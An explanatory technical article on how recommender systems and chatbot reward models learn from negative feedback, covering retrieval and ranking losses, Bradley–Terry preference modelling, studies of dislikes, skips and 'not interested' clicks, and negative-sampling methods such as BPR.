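# Learning from negative feedback in recommender systems and reward models

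## What recommender systems and reward models learn from

A recommender system is software that picks which few items from a large catalogue a particular person will see next, such as videos in a feed, posts on a social network or products in a shop. A reward model, used in training chatbots, gives an answer a single score meant to predict how much people would approve of it. Developers then train the chatbot's language model to produce answers that score well. Both kinds of system learn from records of how people reacted, and many of those reactions are negative. Viewers press dislike or skip a video after a second, and people who compare two chatbot answers reject one by picking the other.

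Explicit feedback is an opinion that a user gives on purpose, such as a like, a dislike, a rating or a report. Implicit feedback is an opinion that engineers infer from behaviour, such as a click, a long watch or a quick skip. Negative feedback is any signal, explicit or implicit, that a person did not want an item or an answer. It is easy to confuse with a lack of feedback. Any one user of a large platform has not reacted to nearly all of the items in its catalogue, often because the system never showed them to that user. These items are called unobserved, and the lack of a reaction does not mean that the user dislikes them.

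### From a viewer's history to the next video

A viewer of a short-video app watches a bread-baking video to the end and likes it, skips a car review after two seconds, and presses dislike on a prank. The app now has to choose the next video, and it has no time to run an elaborate model on the whole catalogue. It therefore chooses in two main stages. Retrieval cuts the catalogue down to a shortlist, and ranking puts the shortlist in order. At YouTube, retrieval reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's teaching page *Recommendation systems overview*. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent systems at Taobao, Tmall, JD and Pinterest that pass between 100 and 1,500 candidates to a ranker.

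Google engineers set out one retrieval model in detail. As Wang, Halpern and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders*, describe it, a neural network condenses the viewer's history into a list of numbers, the user state *s*. Every item *y* in the catalogue has a list of numbers of its own, *v*(*y*). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's logit, a raw score that can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns all the logits into probabilities:

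p(y | s) = exp(s · v(y)) / Σ exp(s · v(y′))

The sum in the denominator runs over every item y′ in the catalogue. Suppose the catalogue held only three videos, with logits of 2 for another baking video, 1 for a car review and 0 for a prank. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities always add up to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others. A real catalogue is far too large to compute the full sum, so engineers estimate it from a sample of items during training. When the app is running, it searches for the items whose numbers best match the user state.

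A viewer's reaction can enter a recommender model as an input feature or a training label. An input feature is information the model uses to make a prediction, and a training label is the outcome it has to predict. Training tries to minimize the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the label. In the basic version of this retrieval model, each training example pairs a history with an item that the viewer then reacted to well. That item is the label, and the loss is −log p(y | s). Our viewer's like can therefore make the baking video a label. The skip and the dislike can enter as input features. Wang and colleagues attach a yes-or-no dislike flag to each item in the history, and the time the viewer spent on the car review reflects the skip.

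When dislikes are an input feature, the network can learn what people tend to enjoy after disliking a prank video. But the loss trains it only to predict what the viewer will enjoy. Wang and colleagues observe that retrieval models often leave negative feedback out of the training objective, so the objective doesn't teach the model what to hold back. Training does lower the disliked prank's logit a little, because it reduces the probability of every item except the label, but that includes videos the viewer would have loved and never saw.

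Many newer recommenders have a different architecture, in which a language model generates the identifier of the next item piece by piece, but they are still trained in this way. According to Chen and colleagues, the first stage of training raises the probability of the item the user chose next and singles out no item as wrong. Most of these systems also still retrieve candidates for a separate ranker. OneRec, from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, is the best-known attempt to replace retrieval and ranking with one model. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) reports that OneRec increased time spent in the main app by 0.01% over the old pipeline, which is effectively a tie. The gain rose to 0.54% with a second stage, in which a separate scoring model chose among OneRec's outputs.

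Ranking gives negative feedback a firmer place. A typical ranker makes several predictions about each video on the shortlist: will this viewer like it, finish it, skip it? For a yes-or-no outcome the model produces a logit *z*, and the logistic function turns it into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function converts a logit of 0 to a probability of one half, large positive logits to probabilities close to 1, and large negative logits to probabilities close to 0. The YouTube Shorts model in *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) uses this function for yes-or-no feedback and the softmax for outcomes with several categories. Its training labels include dislikes.

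The ranker must then combine its predictions into one score per video. In *Learning and Optimization of Implicit Negative Feedback for Industrial Short-video Recommender System*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2023) do this at Kuaishou with a weighted sum. Their model predicts two grades of long view and one kind of skip, which they define as a watch of under three seconds, and they give the skip a negative weight. As a made-up example, suppose a like counts +1 and a skip −0.5. A prank video with a 10% chance of a like and a 60% chance of a skip scores 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20. A baking video with an 8% chance of a like and a 20% chance of a skip scores 0.08 − 0.10 = −0.02, so it ranks first even though the prank video is more likely to get a like.

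Other large platforms describe similar systems. X's documentation of its feed algorithm (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions, including tapping "not interested", blocking or muting the author, and reporting the post. It gives negative weights to blocks, mutes and reports. TikTok predicts how likely a person is to skip a video or mark it "Not interested", and also uses recently skipped videos as input.

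A platform can truthfully say that it trains on dislikes and skips even if its retrieval model was trained only to predict what people enjoy. The ranker can't fully make up for this because it can only reorder the list it receives. If retrieval returns mostly prank videos, the ranker can at best put the few others first.

### From a rater's choice to a trained language model

For some tasks, a program can check a language model's work by running the code or comparing the answer with a known solution. Open-ended requests have no such check, and *RRC* (2026), a paper on building better rewards, describes them as the setting where reward models have to supply the training signal. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. There is no answer key for such a poem, but people can still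 say which one they prefer, and judging writing is usually far easier than producing it.

The basic piece of data for a reward model is a pairwise comparison. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one, which is labelled "chosen", while the other is labelled "rejected". Some raters also record how strong their preference is. Those for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Raters can also judge a single answer, for example with a 4 out of 5 or a thumbs-down. But Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons, reduces them to chosen and rejected, and keeps the ratings as supplementary data. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) notes that a carefully prompted language model often supplies the labels, alone or alongside people.

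The reward model is usually a language model with a new output. It reads the prompt and one answer, and produces a single number, the score, at the last token (a word or piece of a word). Sizes vary a lot. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training methods, keeps a one-billion-parameter Llama model fixed and trains only a small network on top of it, using 8,000 pairs of answers. The resulting model orders the two answers correctly for 60 to 61% of the pairs it trained on, compared with 50% by chance. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chat system in production, starts its reward models from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

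Raters never write down a score, so something has to connect scores to choices. That is the job of the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one option beating another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write *r*(chosen) and *r*(rejected) for the two scores. Then

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

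If the chosen answer scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 2, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is σ(2) = 1 / (1 + 0.135), or about 0.88. A softmax over logits of 3 and 1 gives the same figure, since the logistic function is a softmax with only two options. Scores of 103 and 101 would also give 0.88, so the scores have no fixed zero that marks where bad answers begin.

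To train the reward model, developers start from comparisons with known winners and look for scores that make those outcomes probable. The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also writes as log(1 + e^(−gap)). The logarithm is the natural one. The last column of the table comes from differentiating this loss. It gives the strength of the push that one pair exerts, upwards on the chosen answer's score and downwards on the rejected answer's.

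| Score gap (chosen minus rejected) | Predicted chance that the chosen answer wins | Loss | Push on each score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A pair in the wrong order pushes hard, and a pair that the model already separates well hardly pushes at all. In every row the two pushes are equal in size and opposite in direction. (Recommender engineers have a close relative of this loss, which ranks an item that a user took up above one that got no feedback.)

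The formula makes a strong assumption. Lambert points out that people's preferences shift with framing and over time, and that they can be circular. A rater may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. The score also has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's own taste in one number.

After the reward model is trained, developers train the policy, which is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. The policy generates answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls this sequence, from comparisons to reward model to policy, a main approach to training language models after their initial training on text. Raters don't read most of the new answers. If the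 reward model gives a bad answer a good score, training makes similar answers more probable. Reward-model training doesn't directly aim to prevent this, because developers train reward models to predict raters' choices, which Lambert stresses is a different goal from producing a good policy.

### How positive and negative signals differ

Positive and negative feedback can differ in quantity, in how informative each signal is, and in how training uses them. These differences have separate causes and solutions, though people often group them under the complaint that a system "ignores dislikes".

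Explicit negative feedback is scarce. In the control group of a seven-day experiment at Kuaishou, Pan and colleagues counted 75.6 million likes and 1.56 million taps on the button that asks for fewer similar videos, or about 49 likes for every tap. About 45% of the group's active users liked something, and fewer than 3% used the button. But short-video platforms still get plenty of negative feedback from skips, which Pan and colleagues note are the easiest reaction to collect and often the only one a video gets. Comparisons of answers give equal amounts of positive and negative feedback, because each one yields exactly one chosen and one rejected answer.

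How much a system can learn from a signal is harder to determine. Chang and colleagues point out that a short watch may mean that the viewer disliked the video, quickly got what they wanted from it, or was looking for something else. Positive signals are also ambiguous, since people can watch for a long time out of enjoyment or inertia. Dislikes are stronger evidence but much rarer. A rejected answer is ambiguous for a different reason. It was judged worse than one particular alternative, but either answer may be excellent or terrible.

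Recommender systems and reward models also differ in how they train on negative feedback. In the basic retrieval model, a liked video has its own term in the loss, while a disliked video is at most an input to the model. This difference comes from a design choice and would remain even if dislikes were as common as likes and perfectly clear. In the Bradley–Terry loss used for reward models, the gradient pushes the rejected answer's score down exactly as strongly as it pushes the chosen answer's score up.

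In theory, reward models avoid the fault that holds back many recommenders. But adjusting two scores equally in training does not guarantee equal skill at both ends of the scale. A reward model could still be good at telling a fine answer from a better one and poor at telling a weak answer from a harmful one, for instance because its raters seldom compared weak answers with harmful ones. Does training also handle bad answers less well than good ones in reward models, by some less obvious route? If not, are reward models limited instead by the supply of negative judgements, or by how little each one reveals?

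## What a dislike, a skip or a report tells a system

How much a system can learn from a negative reaction depends on what the person meant by it and how readily people react that way. Someone who reports a video has to tap several times and is claiming that the video is harmful, while a skip takes one swipe and may mean only that the viewer was in a hurry.

### From reports to short watches

The table lists six common signals in rough order, from the most deliberate to the least.

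| Signal | What the person usually means | What the system still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Nobody should see this | Whether the video breaks the rules |
| Block an account or channel | Show me nothing from this source | Almost nothing |
| Dislike | This video is bad, or I disagree with it | What was wrong with it |
| "Not interested" | Show me less of this | What "this" covers |
| Quick skip | Not now | Whether the video was unwanted or badly timed |
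| Short watch | I've seen enough | Whether the viewer lost interest or got what they came for |

Hong (2025), in *Why Social Media Users Press "Not Interested"*, points out that a platform can act on a block or a report without interpreting it, by hiding the account or sending the post to a moderator. Pressing "Not interested" works only if an algorithm can predict which other posts the person would reject.

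It is debatable whether a dislike or a "not interested" click is the stronger negative signal. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) surveyed adult YouTube users in the US. Among people who knew about the "Not interested" button and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to get rid of them. The figure for the dislike button was 38%. So "not interested" is the clearer request about future recommendations, although a dislike may be a harsher judgment of the video.

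Explicit negative signals are rare on live platforms. The Russian social network VK has released records of 40.8 billion short-video views by 10 million people over six months. *VK-LSVD* (Poslavsky, Dorn and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.17 billion likes and 11.9 million dislikes in this data, or one like for every 35 views and one dislike for every 3,400. That is 99 likes per dislike, compared with 49 on Kuaishou. The average person in the VK data pressed dislike about once in the six months. *When Top-ranked Recommendations Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that all explicit signals, including comments as well as dislikes, make up about 0.3% of interactions at the Chinese company Tencent.

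People use these buttons unevenly, so a model that learns only from them learns mostly from people who are unusually willing to press them. De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, analysed a month of Kuaishou data in which "Report" and "Do not recommend" count as one signal. Only about 29% of the sampled users flagged anything. Of those who did, 60% flagged fewer than one in 1,000 of the videos they saw, and 96% flagged fewer than one in 100. The median user who flagged saw 4,623 videos that month, so a rate of one in 1,000 means about five flags. The other 4%, who flagged at least one in 100, make up only about 1% of all sampled users.

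The explicit signal people use most varies with the group researchers ask. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), an interview study, "Not interested" was the most common kind of explicit feedback, mentioned by 21 participants, while blocking and reporting were less common. *Testing user controls with children* (2025), a study for the UK communications regulator Ofcom, asked 13- to 17-year-olds who had changed their content settings which tools they had used. Of these, 64% had blocked someone, 51% had used a "show me less" button and 41% had reported a post. These percentages count anyone who had ever used a tool, so they don't show how often people use it.

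Skips are far more common than reports. On the video service of Tencent News, viewers quickly skipped nearly a quarter of recommended videos. In the Kuaishou data, 21% of interactions had no watch time. In De Toni and colleagues' data, reported and unreported videos had much the same distribution of watch time, with one peak near zero and another near the full length of the video. This gives little support for treating a very short watch as a weak version of a report, or for using it as an early sign of harmful or unwanted content, as De Toni and colleagues suggest.

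Repeat viewings help to explain why. About 9% of the users in that analysis reported a video the second time they saw it, after not reporting it the first time. They watched for half a second on average the first time and nearly 11 seconds the second. De Toni and colleagues suggest that people may look at an objectionable video more closely before they report it. If so, some of the strongest objections come with long watch times, which a system that optimizes watch time would treat as success.

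### How the buttons shape the counts

Few dislikes may mean that people are content, or that they can't find the button. Ofcom's trial gives a rough idea of how much the button's visibility could matter. The researchers showed 2,403 children the same eight harmless videos on a mock app, with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on the screen and "Not interested" behind a three-dot menu. Of the children, 54% liked at least one video, 29% disliked at least one and 5% clicked "Not interested".

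When both thumbs were visible, fewer than twice as many children used the like button as the dislike button, far from a ratio of 99 to 1. The dislike button's position isn't the only reason, because the feed wasn't personalized and the children disliked videos outside their stated interests more often than videos within them. People may also behave differently in an experiment. The trial compared two different buttons, one visible and one in a menu, so some of the gap between 29% and 5% may come from what the buttons mean to children. Still, most of the children gave similar reasons for using either one, chiefly that they didn't enjoy a video or wanted to see less of its topic.

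A cleaner test varied the interface itself. Using YouTube's own controls from a recommendation takes at least two clicks, and removing a video from the watch history means finding it on a separate page. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes a browser extension that put a one-click "Stop Recommending" button on every video. A comparison group had the extension without the button. People with the button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people without it.

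That difference wasn't statistically significant, because participants varied so much. When Mozilla excluded everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference became significant. Excluding people based on the outcome is questionable, but here it probably made the button look less effective, if anything, because a button that encourages feedback will push more of its users past the limit. A doubling is therefore plausible. The absolute rates are less likely to apply to other users, because the participants were volunteers who had installed software to complain about recommendations. Even without the new button, they gave negative feedback on 3.7% of the videos they watched, more than 100 times the rate of dislikes at VK.

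People also have to know that a control exists. Liu and colleagues recruited 300 people, dropped those who failed attention checks, and weighted the rest to match US adult YouTube users in age and gender.

| YouTube control | Knew it existed | Had used it against unwanted videos, among those who knew and had received some |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike | 94% | 38% |
| "Not interested" | 56% | 83% |
| Delete from watch history | 51% | 54% |
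| "Don't recommend channel" | 35% | 81% |

The best-known button was the one people used least for this purpose, and 44% had never heard of "Not interested", which did best in the same researchers' tests with simulated users. YouTube may have changed its menus since the survey, but anyone who trains on such data still faces the problem that a redesign can double the number of dislikes overnight without changing what people think of the videos. A model trained on the old data will then make errors on the new data.

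### How many bits a reaction carries

Information theory offers a way to measure how much an answer tells us. An outcome with probability *p* carries

information = −log₂ p

and the unit is the bit. An outcome with a probability of one half carries 1 bit. A certain outcome carries none, because we learn nothing from what we already expected. Here is the formula applied to two invented viewers and to the VK data.

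| Situation | Reaction | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A viewer likes nine in ten of the videos they see | Like | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| | Dislike | 0.1 | 3.3 |
| A viewer wants one topic out of 100 | Yes | 0.01 | 6.6 |
| | No | 0.99 | 0.014 |
| One view at VK | Like | 0.029 | 5.1 |
| | Dislike | 0.0003 | 11.7 |
| | Neither | 0.97 | 0.04 |

In the first case, a dislike carries about as much information as 22 likes. In the second, a yes carries more information than 450 noes. The rarer answer is more informative, and which answer is rarer depends on what the system shows, so negative feedback is not inherently more or less informative than positive feedback.

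In a mature feed, the recommender has already chosen videos that it predicts the viewer will enjoy, so another like mostly confirms the prediction and a dislike contradicts it. A new user faces a large catalogue, most of which doesn't interest them. If it covers 100 topics, learning that they don't want videos about fly fishing leaves 99 to consider, while a yes identifies a topic they want. A recommender should therefore treat a dislike as more informative as its predictions for that person improve.

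The VK rows measure how surprising a button press is, which isn't the same as how much it reveals about taste. They therefore call for more caution, and the figure for a dislike, though more than twice that for a like, doesn't show that a dislike reveals twice as much about taste. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to want or not want a video, and presses dislike on one in 100 unwanted videos and never on a wanted one. A press then has a probability of 0.005 and carries 7.6 bits. Only 1 of those bits is about whether the viewer wanted the video, since the odds were even before the press. The other 6.6 bits come from the viewer bothering to press the button. If the viewer doesn't press it, the chance that the video was unwanted falls only from 50% to 49.7%.

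If the same viewer skips 70% of the videos they don't want and 30% of those they do, a skip raises the chance that the video was unwanted only to 70%, so each skip is much weaker evidence than a dislike. But the viewer either skips or doesn't skip every video, and both outcomes are evidence. On these invented numbers, skipping gives an average of about 0.12 bits of information per video about what the viewer wants, roughly 24 times as much as the dislike button, which gives about 0.005.

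This advantage depends on the errors being random. If a viewer skips long videos while standing in a queue, and the system interprets this as a dislike of documentaries, a thousand more such skips will only make it more confident in the mistake. A few dislikes can be more useful than their small share of the total information suggests when they correct a systematic error in how the system interprets skips.

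### Why one dislike is hard to generalize

A dislike of one video doesn't give a reason, so it doesn't show which other videos a recommender should hold back. Chen and colleagues describe a case from Tencent in which the recommender showed a food video to a 36-year-old woman whose interests included food, animals and babies. The video closely matched her history, but it showed people barbecuing rabbits, and she found it cruel and upsetting.

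Her reaction has many possible explanations. She might be tired of food videos, or dislike barbecues, this creator, graphic images or the eating of animals that people keep as pets. A system that holds back the videos most similar to the one she rejected will probably remove food videos, which she loves. A like is ambiguous too, but a recommender can recover from a misread like fairly easily, because it shows more food videos and the viewer skips them. After a misread dislike, it stops showing food videos, so the viewer has no chance to correct the mistake.

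To study reasons directly, the Tencent researchers collected about 1,000 cases in which users had said why they disliked a video. They sorted the reasons into three groups:

- The video showed negative events or vulgar content, or conflicted with the viewer's values. One person objected to a sketch in which a director had a child swear at a police officer, because it might teach children to curse.
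- The video was dull.
- The images were disturbing.

A system should respond to these groups differently. Negative feedback on a dull basketball video is little evidence that the user dislikes basketball, but negative feedback on a disturbing image may be a reason to avoid similar images on any subject.

Hong's interviews add reasons that no analysis of the video could find. Hong asked 28 people who often used "Not interested" on Instagram to review the app's record of the posts they had marked. Several had marked posts because of personal experiences. One avoided advice about a scholarship they had been denied twice, and another avoided posts about an ex-girlfriend's personality type. Some worried that anyone who saw their screen would take the feed as a picture of their interests. Some had marked posts they enjoyed, such as craft videos that held their attention but later felt like a waste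 of time.

Repetition was another common reason. One person didn't mind dance challenges but had seen too many, and expected to start disliking even the music if they kept appearing. This complaint is about the feed rather than the post, so the right response is to show fewer dance challenges for a while. A model that scores each video separately can't represent this complaint.

The interviewees also chose "Not interested" because it changed only their own feed, whereas they saw a dislike as a judgement on the creator's work and a report as a demand for punishment. But some pressed it on posts they thought harmful to everyone, because reporting took too many steps or seemed pointless. So a platform that uses only reports to find harmful posts will miss some of these objections. The interviewees were 28 frequent users of one button on one app, so the interviews show the range of reasons but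 not how common each one is.

If the reasons behind negative feedback matter, a system might do better by predicting them. Chen and colleagues built a system to do this from language models that can also process images. One part writes a profile of the viewer from their history, another analyses the title and 16 frames of the video, and a third predicts whether the viewer will react badly and why. In training, the model receives a reward for predicting the reaction correctly and, if it does, a second reward for naming the right type of reason. For explicit complaints, which come with a stated reason, a third reward measures how well the model's explanation matches the viewer's words.

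The system was fairly good at spotting videos that had drawn explicit complaints. It caught 81% of them, and 71% of the videos it flagged had in fact drawn a complaint. It chose the right type of reason 65% of the time, against 57% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Predicting skips was much harder. The paper's figures imply that somewhat under a third of the test videos were skipped, so a program that never predicted a skip would have been right about 70% of the time, while the system's overall accuracy was 61%. It caught 78% of the skips, but six in ten of the skips it predicted didn't happen.

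Even so, the results on Tencent News were large. The researchers let the existing recommender choose candidates and used their system to remove those likely to provoke a bad reaction. The average share of a video that people watched rose from 47.6% to 53.8%. Fast skips fell from 23.7% to 14.3% of recommended videos, and dislikes from 0.61% to 0.35%. (The improvements of 6.2% and 9.4% in the paper's abstract are differences in percentage points.)

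The filter's error rates in the skip test suggest why it helped so much despite being so inaccurate. A filter with those rates would remove about half of all candidates, including almost half of the videos that the viewer would have watched, but also most of those the viewer would have skipped. A feed with plenty of candidates would still have enough good videos left, and its skip rate would fall from 23.7% to about 11%, not far from the 14.3% that the researchers measured.

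The size of these gains is uncertain, though the direction is believable. The paper describes the test as covering "selected users" over a few days, but doesn't give their number or a margin of error, or mention random assignment. The starting dislike rate was also twice the share that the paper gives for all explicit signals together, so these users may not have been typical. The test also doesn't separate the effect of knowing the reasons from that of adding a second, stricter filter.

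### Whether people mean punishment as the opposite of reward

Engineers often score a like as a positive number and a dislike as a negative one, which treats the two as opposite amounts of the same thing. To test whether people use them that way, researchers have asked volunteers to teach a simple learning program.

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, had 18 people train Sophie, a character in a kitchen game, to bake a cake. Sophie began by acting more or less at random. Players couldn't give orders, but they could send a reward between −1 and +1 at any moment, and the program learned to choose actions that led to higher rewards. On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most players already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still getting most things wrong, so Sophie's improvement can't be the only reason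 for the high share of praise.

The researchers suggested that players may have treated Sophie as a pupil who needed encouragement, and several players said they expected praise to work better. Or players may have given up on punishment because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Thomaz and colleagues planned to test these ideas by adding a separate way to encourage Sophie and by having it undo an action after a negative reward, for instance by putting down an object it had just picked up. MacQuarrie (2012), a student's summary of the follow-up paper, reports that changing the reward channel evened out positive and negative rewards, and that the version that undid punished actions learned faster.

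If the second explanation is right, people who press "not interested" on a recommendation and see no change may stop pressing, and the platform will then record fewer complaints because it handled the earlier ones badly. Some of Hong's interviewees suspected that Instagram ignored them, but one responded by marking every unwanted post they saw, so the number of complaints could rise or fall.

Fifteen of the 18 players also praised an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, apparently to get Sophie to pick it up. The program treated this as a reward for its last action. In *Asymmetric Interpretations of Positive and Negative Human Feedback*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal draw a similar conclusion about punishment from experiments with a robot and a computer game: negative feedback is partly a comment on what the learner has done and partly guidance about what it should do next.

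This suggests that people use feedback to send messages. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested that idea with a situation in which a learner who treats rewards as messages would behave differently from one who treats them as incentives. An owner wants his dog, Fido, to walk along a path to the house, and gives him a biscuit for each step in the right direction. Fido will learn the route if he takes a biscuit to mean "that was correct". But if he only wants as many biscuits as possible, he should step forward and back forever, because going inside would end the supply. The owner could prevent this by punishing each step back by more than a biscuit is worth, or by giving a biscuit only when Fido reaches the house.

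The two kinds of learner need different mathematics. The biscuit-maximizing Fido adds up the rewards he expects and picks the action with the largest total. The other Fido uses Bayes' rule to work out which behaviour the owner has in mind:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

If feedback is treated as a message, a behaviour is more likely to be the one a dog's owner wants if an owner who wanted it would have given that feedback. Ho and colleagues ran three sets of experiments in which people trained virtual dogs. In the first, people judged individual actions. In the second, they trained a dog that the researchers had programmed to improve. In the third, they taught either learners that maximize reward or learners that treat feedback as a message. In all three, people strongly tended to give feedback as a message, even though this can teach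 a reward-maximizing learner the wrong behaviour.

*Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* extends the finding to punishment between people. Its participants expected a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one, and in some situations they preferred the harmless one. They also expected learning to depend on how easily the punished person could work out what the punishment meant.

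How a recommender combines signals matters most when they conflict. If a like counts as +1 and a dislike as −1, the two sum to zero, even though a user can enjoy food videos and still not want a particular one. Some of Hong's interviewees believed that Instagram cancelled such signals against each other. One had to watch gossip videos to the end to decide whether to reject them, and suspected that the long watch outweighed the "Not interested" that followed.

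These experiments apply best to deliberate feedback, because most people who scroll through a feed aren't trying to teach it anything. But the boundary between deliberate and ordinary behaviour isn't clear. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* identifies nine ways people use ordinary actions to steer a feed on purpose, such as liking a post to get more like it. Some of the Instagram users also avoided opening posts they disliked, so that the app wouldn't count a tap as interest. The platform's records don't distinguish that decision from never having noticed the post.

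## Handling items that received no feedback

Most recommenders have worked without dislikes by using the items people left alone as a substitute. If a shop records only purchases, a model could predict that every customer wants every product without contradicting the records, so it also needs examples of what customers don't want. These can only come from the products a customer hasn't bought, which include both products the customer would hate and products they would love but have never seen. The survey *Negative Sampling in Recommendation* (2024) covers more than 230 papers on how to choose negative examples from this mixture.

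### Weak zeros

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky used all the items without feedback when they built a recommender for a digital television service. Their data covered four weeks of viewing on about 300,000 set-top boxes, with some 17,000 programmes. Only 32 million (0.6%) of the 5.1 billion pairs of a box and a programme had any viewing. Hu and colleagues argued that most of the negative feedback must be in the other 99.4%, mixed with programmes that people hadn't heard of or weren't free to watch.

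Their method gives every pair a target *p* and a confidence *c*, based on the amount watched, *w*, where 1 is one full viewing:

p = 1 if w > 0, and p = 0 if w = 0

c = 1 + 40w

The model's score *x* comes from multiplying a list of numbers for the box by a list for the programme, as in the retrieval model described earlier. Training minimizes

loss = Σ c · (p − x)² + a penalty on large numbers in the lists

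where the sum runs over all 5.1 billion pairs and the penalty discourages the model from memorizing the data. A programme watched once in full has a confidence of 41 and an unwatched one has a confidence of 1. Each zero is therefore weak, but there are a lot of them. If all 32 million watched pairs were single full viewings, their confidences would add up to 1.3 billion, against 5.1 billion for the unwatched pairs.

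Hu and colleagues tested the model on the following week's viewing, excluding programmes that a box had already played. They measured the average position in the model's list of the programmes that people went on to watch. A random order would put these programmes 50% of the way down the list, and ranking by popularity put them 16.5% of the way down. The model put them 10.5% of the way down when all pairs had equal confidence and 8.6% when confidence varied.

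The method sets the target to 1 after any viewing at all. In these tests, Hu and colleagues replaced 40*w* with a logarithmic formula, under which a viewer who changed channel after 5% of a programme added 84% as much confidence as one who watched to the end. The method treats this as a like, although it would be a quick skip in a modern feed. Hu and colleagues mention that engineers could require a minimum amount of viewing.

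### Ranking what people chose above the rest

*BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler et al., 2012; first published in 2009) argues against giving items without feedback a target of 0, because the recommender will later have to rank those same items. A model flexible enough to fit the data perfectly would score them all 0, and only measures such as a penalty on large parameter values prevent this.

Their alternative, Bayesian personalized ranking (BPR), asks only that an item the user took up should outscore one that got no feedback. Each training example consists of a user *u*, an observed item *i* and an unobserved item *j*:

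P(u prefers i to j) = σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j))

loss = −log σ(x(u, i) − x(u, j))

Training again penalizes large parameter values. The television data would yield more than 500 billion such triples, so the training program samples them at random. It never compares two unobserved items with each other, so the model can still rank them.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives for reward models, with different names for the scores, so the same line of code could compute both losses.

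| | BPR recommender | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A user | A prompt |
| Winner | An item the user took up | The answer the rater chose |
| Loser | An item with no feedback, perhaps never seen | An answer the rater read and rejected |
| Who compared the two | Nobody | The rater |

In BPR, the losing item may be one the person never saw, and this changes what the scores mean. Take many people with the same taste, and let *f* be the chance that one of them takes up a given item. Among people who took up exactly one of two items, the odds that it was the first are *f*₁(1 − *f*₂) to *f*₂(1 − *f*₁), if the two events are independent. If triples are sampled at random, the loss is smallest when the scores reproduce those odds, which happens when each item's score is log(*f* / (1 − *f*)). BPR therefore ranks items by *f*, which is the chance of seeing an item multiplied by the chance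 of taking it up once seen. An item that few people see will rank low however much they would like it. Reward models don't have this problem, because a rater sees both answers.

BPR in this form also treats a disliked video the same as one the user never saw. Both count as items the user didn't choose, and the program is no more likely to pick the disliked one as the less preferred item in a training pair.

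### Which items to use as negatives

Random sampling is the most popular way to choose the item that should rank lower in each training pair, according to the review *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024). It is inefficient because the model already scores most randomly chosen items well below the preferred item, so training on those pairs hardly changes the scores. One alternative is to sample popular items more often, since a person who hasn't chosen a popular item is more likely to have seen it and passed it over. Another is hard negative sampling, which picks unobserved items that the model scores highly. *SAHC-NS* (2026) describes a common two-step version that draws a small pool of unobserved items and then picks from it.

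Hard negatives are items that received no feedback but that the model scores highly, so they are also the items the recommender would show next. If the model is accurate, many of them are false negatives, which the person would want but training treats as unwanted.

Rajpal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Before Sampling*, measured how many sampled negatives were really hidden positives. They used KuaiRec, a dataset in which 1,411 Kuaishou users saw almost all of 3,327 videos, so the right answers are known. They thinned the data until about 5% of outcomes were positive, hid three quarters of the positives from the training program, and checked the negatives it drew. Among those with a known answer, 4.7% of random negatives were hidden positives, compared with 6.9% of hard negatives and 9.9% of the very hardest. The first recommendation was right 33% of the time with hard sampling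 and 24% with random sampling, but hard sampling did worse over the whole ranking.

Some methods try to identify the false negatives. *Simplify and Robustify Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2020) found that false negatives score as highly as true hard negatives, but the model's predictions for false negatives vary less. *Dual-Tree LLM-Enhanced Negative Sampling for Implicit Collaborative Filtering* (2026) uses a language model to find likely false negatives and relabels them as positives.

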